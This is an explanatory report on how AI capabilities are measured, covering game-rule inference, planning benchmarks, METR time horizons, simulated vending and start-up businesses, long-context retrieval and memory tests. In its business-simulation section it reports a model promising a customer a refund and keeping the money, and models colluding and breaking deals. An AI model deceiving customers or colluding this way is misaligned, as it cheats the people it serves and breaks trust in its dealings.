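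Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew. After five moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.4% of positions exactly right, or 65.3% when it also had to choose the moves. If each step had an independent 95.6% chance of success, the model would get about 80% right after five steps (0.956⁵). Its actual accuracy was lower, perhaps because it also had to derive the starting position and because an early mistake can cause later ones.

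Some of the errors were probably in formatting rather than reasoning. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 30% of the time after five moves, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was exactly right 100% of the time. In one passage, Świechowski and colleagues attribute the errors to complex interactions, and in another to bad formatting. The scores fit the formatting explanation better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial credit was also exactly 30%. Its answers were therefore either perfect or scored zero, as happens when software can't read them.

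A model that reads "rook" in the rules could rely on what it knows about chess, so the researchers then replaced the names with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", while keeping the logic of each game the same. The table gives the share of positions that each model got exactly right after five moves.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
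|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost most of its accuracy under every disguise. Dictionary words reduced accuracy the most, probably because their ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. The disguises also reduced accuracy more over longer sequences. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

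Familiar meanings could mislead the models even when a game wasn't disguised. The written rules of a trading game called farmers left out the fact that a player who buys a new commodity loses the old one. The Gemini models filled in the missing rule, as a person might well do, and so predicted positions that the rules as written didn't produce.

The results show that these models depended on familiar words and lost accuracy over several steps. They don't establish a gap between models and people, because the study had no human players. Most people would find pages of logical notation about "term1" and "term2" exhausting, and they would surely make mistakes after ten moves. The four models are also much older than the ones that solved ARC-AGI-3.

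### Learning that lasts for one game

Astra's knowledge of the controls of s5i5 is in its notes, its preserved reasoning and the condensed record of play, not in its weights. The notes, reasoning and record all belong to one attempt at one game, so a model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without any lasting memory.

The human results can't show whether learning lasts, because neither ARC-AGI-3 nor AI GameStore brought people back to a game they had already played. ARC Prize wanted only first runs so that it would measure learning and not memorization. To find out, a tester would have to bring both the people and the models back to the same games a week later and count their actions again.

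The scores also don't measure improvement from one game to the next. The people played about nine games in a session, so they could learn that the opening level is easy or that trying every key helps. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game, so its results can't show whether the model would learn its tenth game faster than its first.

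## Testing planning over many steps

A player who has worked out a game's rules still has to plan, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting its result. For example, a traveler with a noon flight works backward from the flight time to choose a train, and rejects the 10:40 because it would reach the airport too late.

A traveler with a flight to catch may make a sound plan and then board the wrong train, which is a failure to carry out the plan. If the right train is canceled and the traveler keeps waiting on the platform, that is a failure to revise it. Either way the traveler misses the flight, so a test that records only the outcome can't distinguish bad planning from bad execution or bad revision. Much of the disagreement about whether language models can plan comes from confusing these three failures.

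### Blocksworld with and without its names

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about blocks on a table. The planner gets a starting arrangement and a goal, and can move one block at a time, only if nothing is on top of it. If block C is on block A and the goal is to have A on B, the plan has to begin by moving C off A. Software can check any plan by confirming that each move is legal when it is made and that the last one reaches the goal.

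*PlanBench* (2022) turned such problems into a test for language models. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names, so that picking up a block might become "attack". Świechowski and colleagues later did the same with their games. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does equally well on Blocksworld with or without the disguise.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in the first tests, GPT-3 and another early model, BLOOM, did badly on problems with at most five blocks, most of them solvable in eight steps or fewer. A preliminary human baseline for finding the shortest plan was 70%. A second 2023 paper with the same main title reports that one model solved 17 of 600 disguised problems and another solved 1.

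Reasoning models did better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024) that OpenAI's o1 solved 247 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, or 41%, and 224 when the names were random. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 and was about 300 times as fast.

Some later models have nearly solved PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four of the benchmark's problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and its scores varied widely between sets. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets when it worked inside a pipeline built around a formal planning language, but it did much worse alone.

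PlanBench's small problems can no longer separate the best models, so *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 newly generated, harder ones. These cover eight domains from an international planning competition, and the Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in a formal language, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The table shows how many problems each system solved, first with the original names and then with random strings in their place.

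| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, a specialized planner, won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over it could be chance, but a general language model that roughly matches it can clearly make plans of this kind.

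Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains despite the random names. For example, it identified a grid with boxes to push as the puzzle Sokoban. If recognition explained its score, the random names should have hurt it more in the four domains it never recognized. But it lost a smaller share of the problems it had solved before in those domains (7 of 141) than in the recognized ones (a net 7 of 104).

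But a long plan doesn't always require much looking ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which works for any number of blocks. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps, but it was for an elevator problem, where taking passengers one at a time also works. Sokoban requires more looking ahead, because one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

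The test also accepts any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage there. Those planners also need far less computation, usually a few seconds on a single processor core.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complicated enough. They gave models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the models had to write out at least 1,023 moves for 10 disks.

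As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Critics objected that the models had run out of tokens, since most models were limited to 64,000. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000. The prompt also told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, so a model that followed instructions would write the list twice and need about 82,000 tokens. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles, and the revised paper drops those with more than 12 disks. But it can't explain the failures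 at 8 disks, where the list takes under 3,000 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

The second objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reexamined this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, confirms that the original tests included unsolvable cases. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. It adds that models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the unsolvable cases don't explain the collapse.

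Reruns helped separate making a plan from carrying it out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Apple's researchers instead put the solution method in the prompt, so that models only had to follow it. Performance didn't improve on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

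On the Tower of Hanoi, then, the models could give a working method but couldn't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake, which is a real weakness in execution. Writing the program is weak evidence that they can devise new plans, because the solution is in many textbooks and was probably in their training data. The River Crossing failures are better evidence about planning, though Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare online, so unfamiliarity may be part of the cause.

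Apple's researchers also tested whether the collapse came from the randomness in how software picks each token. Removing that randomness from DeepSeek-R1 didn't help. The model's performance collapsed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of its attempts with the randomness.

All of these models were old by late 2026. Corrêa and colleagues later obtained valid plans of more than 200 steps from newer models. Although the puzzles and scoring differ, this result makes it hard to treat the 2025 collapse as a permanent limit on plan length.

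### How errors compound

As with legal moves in a chess game, a small chance of error at each step can ruin a long plan. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake is fatal, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,023 correct steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.003% | 69 |
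| 99.9% | 90% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If a model's error rate per step falls to a tenth, the plans it can complete half the time become about ten times as long. Two models that look almost the same on a short test can therefore differ greatly on a long one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

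The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested the first assumption by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Long inputs were only part of the reason. Models also made more mistakes when the context window already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. For a model that doesn't reason first, applying the formula to its accuracy on short tasks will overestimate its accuracy on long ones.

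Apple's results also conflict with a constant error rate. If models averaged one mistake every 40 moves, roughly where the first errors appeared with 8 disks, they would finish the 31-move puzzle with 5 disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. Its mistakes evidently depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves made.

Correcting mistakes raises the chance of finishing a long task. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In Apple's test, one illegal move in the final answer made the whole solution wrong. A programmer, by contrast, can run the code, see an error message and fix the problem, though some mistakes, such as deleting a file, may be permanent.

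### METR's time horizons

Software projects, unlike puzzles, have no natural count of steps, so METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

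A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and come mostly from software, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that agents can do 12 hours of any office job.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied the following horizons from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if mistakes came at a constant rate and nobody corrected them. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), which equals 80% when t is about 0.32h.

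| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the simple formula predicts, so how long a task takes people doesn't by itself determine whether an agent fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

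METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the longest horizons. When METR (2026) released the current set in January, it acknowledged that the set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October it had logged no later update, so the chart had no figure for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring a horizon of several days precisely would require a different set of tasks.

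Within its range, the test does require agents to build on their earlier steps. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes another fault and the programmer has to remember what has already failed. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and also much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

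### Running a simulated business

Sixteen hours of work requires much less planning than a career. Simulated businesses cover months, and an early decision about stock or prices can affect everything that follows. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was very simple, but the models often performed worse as the run went on.

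The successor test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, but this estimate isn't based on the scores of people who took the test.

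A model can also raise its balance through bad conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired candy bar and then kept the money. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The vending machines in that contest competed with one another, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

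Newer tests compare models with fixed business rules that use no language model. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. Orders took three days to arrive, goods expired, and every visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The rules estimated demand from recent sales and restocked weekly.

GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan and beat the rules' 211,000 in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the rules. Every run made money. This October 2026 result is good evidence that one recent model can manage a simple business over several months, and that other models from the same period do worse than a conventional inventory formula.

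The logs contain failures of both execution and revision. In one run, Kimi K3 sent 49 restocking instructions for products the warehouse didn't have enough of, and the software rejected all of them. It had checked the total stock but not the stock of each product. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash once tried to send four units to each of four machines when only three units remained. It fixed the problem that day, then issued the same impossible instructions five days later. Shi and colleagues warn that these examples don't show how common such failures are.

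*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulated 500 days of running a software start-up. The company began with $1 million and no customers, and the models could set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate contracts. The models couldn't see how satisfied customers were or how much customers would pay, and had to infer both from sales data and complaints. At the start of each simulated week, the harness cleared the model's history except for a file of notes the model had written.

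Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million, respectively. But all three were inconsistent across their three runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol going bankrupt twice and the other two once each. In their best runs, Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the simulation, while Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had plenty of cash.

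A fixed set of rules earned $15.8 million, more than any model. This comparison is less fair than the one in *AutoVend* because the researchers chose the rules by trying many versions in the simulation and keeping the best, while the models had no such practice. The harness also affected the results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day.

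### Short plans and long ones

Hassabis's claim that models can plan over short periods but not long ones matches some of these results. Newer models can complete software tasks that take a person hours, while most models do worse than simple rules when running a simulated start-up over months. But these tests differ in more than length. A software task has a clear goal and quick feedback. In the start-up simulation, the model has to discover how its market works, wait weeks for results and respond to competitors.

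A fair test of the claim would change the task's length and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues nearly did this when they shortened their simulation from 500 days to 50. No model they tested finished above its starting balance, and they concluded that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal. That may be right, but a start-up pays for advertising and research long before the revenue arrives, so even a good manager might lose money in 50 days.

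In 13 of the 15 runs in *AutoVend*, the models' assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. However, the weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed, so this doesn't show that the models' planning got worse.

The best models can produce valid plans of hundreds of steps when the rules are written down and the goal is fixed, so the puzzle results are evidence against a simple limit on plan length. Models have clearer difficulties when they have to discover the rules, keep track of commitments and change a plan that has stopped working. GPT-6.1 Sol's success suggests that models are improving at some of these tasks too, though it comes from three runs in one simulated world.

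None of these tests covers a plan like Hassabis's example of a four-year degree. The longest lasts 500 simulated days, which a computer can run much faster than real time, and is scored on a single number at the end. A student has to decide whether the degree is still worth having, perhaps after failing a course or losing interest, and has to depend on other people with their own plans. The business tests also lack human scores on the same simulations, so they can show that a model plans worse than a set of rules but not how its planning compares with an ordinary person's.

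## Testing memory within and across conversations

In the start-up simulation, software cleared the model's history every simulated week and kept only the model's notes. A model that repeated an old mistake might never have written the lesson down, or it might have had the note and failed to use it. Both failures look like forgetting, but a tester needs different evidence to detect each.

### Where a system keeps information

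An assistant can draw on general knowledge in its weights, the current conversation in its context window, and records outside the model, such as saved notes and old chats. Software has to copy a record into the context window before the model can use it.

Storing information means keeping it in one of these places, and retrieving it means getting it back later. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a dinner menu in May. If the software never saved the allergy, storage failed. If it saved the allergy but didn't copy it into the new conversation, retrieval failed. If the model has the record in its context window and suggests almond cake anyway, storage and retrieval both worked, but the model didn't use the record.

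Retrieval from the weights is harder to examine, because nobody can look up a fact in them as in a file. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, count hallucination as a retrieval failure and report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon did best on AA-Omniscience, a newer test of knowledge and hallucination, but scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. A model that gives a wrong date may never have stored the right one, so these scores don't separate poor retrieval from missing knowledge.

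### Finding things in one long text

The simplest test of a long context is called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence, such as "The locker code is 4471", in a long unrelated text and asks for the code. This is too easy, because the question shares the words "locker code" with the answer and nothing else in the text resembles it, so an ordinary word search would pass. Language models were close to perfect by October 2024, when a Google DeepMind researcher called the test "well saturated", as OODA Loop's *DeepMind’s Michelangelo benchmark reveals limitations of long-context LLMs* (2024) reported. But models still had weaknesses that this test missed. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from the period of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

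The test is harder when the question shares no words with the hidden sentence. For example, the tester hides "Marta can't eat almonds" in a long text and asks who should avoid the marzipan. Searching for the question's words won't find the sentence, so the model has to connect marzipan with almonds. The tester should also ask the question with just a page of text, to check that the model knows what marzipan contains. *SCOUT* (2026) cites an older benchmark on which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was implicit.

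Another way to test memory is to hide several similar items. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly makes the same request, and it has to reproduce the reply to one particular request, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. If the conversation contains eight poems about rain, for example, the model might have to reproduce the fifth, which a word search alone couldn't pick out because it would find all eight.

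The table gives 2026 scores on the eight-item version. OpenAI published the results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other scores are second-hand and come from the software vendor CodingFleet and from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which relays figures from Anthropic.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
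| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 78.3% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 25.9% (at 1 million) |

Newer models don't always do better on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, and CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favor of honesty. Still, the best models have nearly solved the test. Willison commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts.

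That is fair for this kind of retrieval, but Astra did much worse on GraphWalks, which requires a model to follow connections through a long list of links. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Astra scored 71.8%, against 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compares recall with two other uses of a long context. In state tracking, the model has to compute an answer that the text doesn't contain, for example by following balls under cups through a long series of swaps. In pattern learning, the model infers someone's habits from many examples, for instance to predict which move a particular chess player would choose in a new position.

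In one study, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, received inputs of 512,000 tokens. They were nearly perfect at recall, but when they had to track cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, they often did no better than crude strategies such as guessing. Across the 30 models in the study, pattern learning also got worse with long inputs, although the additional examples should make it easier.

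The state-tracking results partly reflect the rules of the test. The researchers told models not to rely on code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. If describing a swap takes ten tokens, a 512,000-token input contains about 50,000 swaps, far too many to work through in writing within that budget. Yen and colleagues say that a person with enough time could solve all the state-tracking tasks perfectly, but they didn't give the models comparable room to reason. They also found that reasoning models often used up their budget without making much progress.

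### Advertised and usable length

The advertised length of a context window is the largest input a model accepts. It was 4,096 tokens for ChatGPT in November 2022, a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and two million for Grok 4.20 in February 2026, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026).

A model's usable length is the longest input with which it still does a particular task to a set standard. On the eight-item test with a pass mark of 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol passes only up to 512,000 tokens, while Astra passes up to a million. With a pass mark of 70%, both pass up to a million. A single figure for usable length therefore means little unless the tester names the task and the pass mark.

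In 2025 some models performed poorly on long texts that fit within their advertised limits. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* reported that o3's accuracy on questions about long stories collapsed at 192,000 tokens, although its window was 200,000. Meta advertised a window of up to ten million tokens for Llama 4, but in practice the model ignored too much of a long text to be useful for complex tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a million tokens, but its score on *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis of a whole collection of documents, fell from 80 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million.

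Length is only part of what makes long-context tasks difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder.

Developers can also avoid long inputs by having software condense the context often. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that this reduced leading models' accuracy little or not at all on a broad range of long tasks. It also saves money, because the last tokens in a long context can cost up to seven times as much to generate as the first. But a model can have good average accuracy and still occasionally lose an important detail. OpenAI says that each round of condensing can leave out why an earlier fix failed or how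 a component behaves. Its coding tool Codex now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details missing from its notes.

### A working year in tokens

A long enough window might seem to make other kinds of memory unnecessary. To see how long it would have to be, assume that an office worker takes in 30,000 tokens an hour. This rate is an assumption and not a measurement. Reading steadily at 250 words a minute would come to about 20,000 tokens an hour, and conversations, screens and pictures could add much more. Over 2,000 working hours,

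30,000 × 2,000 = 60,000,000 tokens,

which would fill sixty windows of one million tokens. One such window would last about 33 hours, less than a normal working week. If the true rate were only 10,000 tokens an hour, the year would still fill twenty windows.

To match a person's memory of a year, a system needs some way to choose what to keep and to find it again months later. It doesn't need 60 million tokens of memory, because people don't remember their year word for word.

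### Facts from earlier conversations

LongMemEval is a widely used test of this ability. It has 500 questions, each with a history of many separate conversations between a user and an assistant. According to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the shorter version of the history has around 115,000 tokens in roughly 50 conversations, and the longer version has about 1.5 million tokens in 500 conversations. The conversations' dates span about 33 months, according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026). The questions test five abilities, shown here with invented examples.

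| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Extracting a fact | What is the user allergic to? |
| Combining conversations | How many dinner parties has the user planned? |
| Reasoning about time | Did the user move house before or after changing jobs? |
| Updating a fact | Where does the user work now, having left the job mentioned earlier? |
| Declining to answer | What is the user's dog called, if the user never mentioned a dog? |

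Only 30 of the 500 questions rest on a false premise and should be declined. A system that never declines could still score 94% overall, so those 30 are worth reporting separately, as *GRAVITY* (2026) does.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports overall scores mostly between 68% and 85% for systems with added memory. The memory system in *Cognis* (2026), which replaces an outdated fact instead of keeping both versions, correctly answered 92.3% of questions about updated facts, as judged by GPT-4.1. It scored 84.2% on questions about time, which rose to 92.5% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Some of the earlier mistakes therefore came from the model that wrote the answers, not from the stored records.

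The system retrieved a relevant memory for only 80% of the questions about time, so some of the correct answers apparently came without one. Other retrieved text may have contained the same information, or the model may have guessed. Asking the same questions with the memory switched off would show how many the model can guess correctly.

*ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that LongMemEval doesn't test memory across conversations, because the whole history can go into a single prompt. This is true of the shorter version when a tester runs it that way, since its 115,000 tokens fit easily into a modern context window. The objection applies less when a memory system has to process the history first and then answer from its own records. LoCoMo, another common test, has a similar problem and includes no updated facts, as *Chronos* (2026) points out.

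LongMemEval also covers only facts that someone stated in a conversation. It has no questions about how a person would respond to a new proposal, which a colleague who has worked with them for a year can often predict.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests more strictly whether systems update what they remember. Its test, Memora, uses conversations spread over weeks, months and quarters, and penalizes a system for relying on an outdated fact even if its final answer looks right. For instance, a system might choose a restaurant based on a user's old address, and the restaurant might happen to suit the new address too. The four language models in the study often reused obsolete information, and six systems with added long-term memory did only a little better. This suggests that high LongMemEval scores for updated facts overstate how well such systems keep track of changes.

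### Tracing a failure to its cause

A tester can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone which part of the system failed. To find out, the tester needs a log of what the software stored and what it copied into the context window, and a control condition that changes only one thing.

| Failure | Example | What to look for in the log | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | Almonds on the menu for a user with a nut allergy | Whether the software saved the allergy, and whether it reached the context window | State the allergy in the prompt |
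| Stale fact | Restaurants in a city the user has left | The dates of the old and new records | Delete the old record and ask again |
| Invented memory | "You told me your dog is called Rex" | Any mention of a dog in past conversations | Ask the same question with an empty history |

If almonds stay on the menu when the prompt states the allergy, better storage won't help. If they disappear, testers can check the log to see whether the software failed to save the allergy or failed to retrieve it. For an invented memory, testers can give the model an empty history and see whether it still makes up a name for the dog. If it declines then but invents a name when it has the user's real history, something in the records may have misled it, such as a mention of a friend's dog.

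Memory is easier to test in some products than in others. Reece (2026) notes that Codex and the agent OpenClaw keep their memories in text files, which makes them fairly transparent. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers about them, but a tester who sees only a summary can't be sure which stored detail led to an answer.

### Saved memories and the storage score

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage when the model was tested without external tools. ChatGPT, the product, already had some memory by then. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it gained saved notes in April 2024 and a background process called "dreaming", which drew on a user's past chats, in April 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced this combination with a new version of dreaming that also updates memories over time. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July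 2026". Using an outdated memory, ChatGPT had recommended takeaway food in Singapore to a user who was back home in California.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports large improvements in OpenAI's own tests. The success rate for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Following preferences improved from 31.4% to 71.3%, and staying current from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These figures have no human baseline, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them. Even if they are accurate, the newest system still failed to recall facts about the user roughly one time in six and got about a quarter of the time-dependent questions wrong.

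It is unclear whether these memories would earn points for storage under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because the only external tool their rules mention is internet search. The researchers criticize systems that look up documents for lacking a "persistent, updatable store for private interactions", and ChatGPT's memory fits that description fairly well. However, they also say that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for integrated memory, and their example of a real solution is a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. ChatGPT already had saved notes and the first version of dreaming when they published GPT-5's score of zero, so they probably wouldn't count such records.

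A more lenient grader, who treated the memory as part of the system, would still have to give it the full set of tests. ChatGPT's profiles are well suited to some of them, such as one in which a user mentions a new body weight and, after a week's worth of other experience, asks for a calculation that depends on it. Other tests require the system to reproduce a limerick exactly, match faces to names or redraw a labeled circuit diagram after 48 hours' worth of experience. At 30,000 tokens an hour, that is 1.44 million tokens, more than most context windows hold. A prose profile of the user's work, hobbies and travel would probably not preserve a circuit diagram, so even this grader would be unlikely to award all ten points.

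## Testing whether a system improves with experience

An AI office assistant can repeat last week's correction word for word and still file the next invoice in the wrong place. To find out whether it has learned, a tester has to compare its later work with what the same system would have done without the correction.

### Why a high score isn't learning

A system's score reflects both what it could already do and what it learned during the test. A rising score is poor evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Suppose two systems each work through the same five tasks, each worth up to 100 points. The tester runs each system twice, once letting it keep its experience from task to task and once erasing that experience before each task.

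| Task | System A, with experience | System A, fresh start | System B, with experience | System B, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 32 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 44 | 30 |
| 4 | 85 | 85 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 68 | 40 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** | **44** | **30** |

System A outscores System B on every task but learns nothing from experience. Its scores rise by 20 points only because the tasks get easier. By the fifth task, System B scores 28 points higher than it would without experience.

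Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference the gain. If r is the score on a task, then

gain = r(with experience) − r(fresh start).

The difficulty of a task affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalized gain = (average with experience − average from fresh starts) / (maximum − average from fresh starts).

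System B's normalized gain is (44 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 20%, and System A's is zero. An employer with five tasks to do would still choose System A, so a tester should report both the scores and the gain.

### Plasticity, stability and generalization

Experience can make a system better in one respect and worse in another. Plasticity is the ability to learn from new tasks. An assistant has it if, after one correction, it files the next invoices of that kind properly. Stability is the ability to keep old skills, such as filing the kinds of invoice the assistant already handled correctly. Generalization is the ability to use a lesson on a different task, such as applying the corrected procedure to expense claims.

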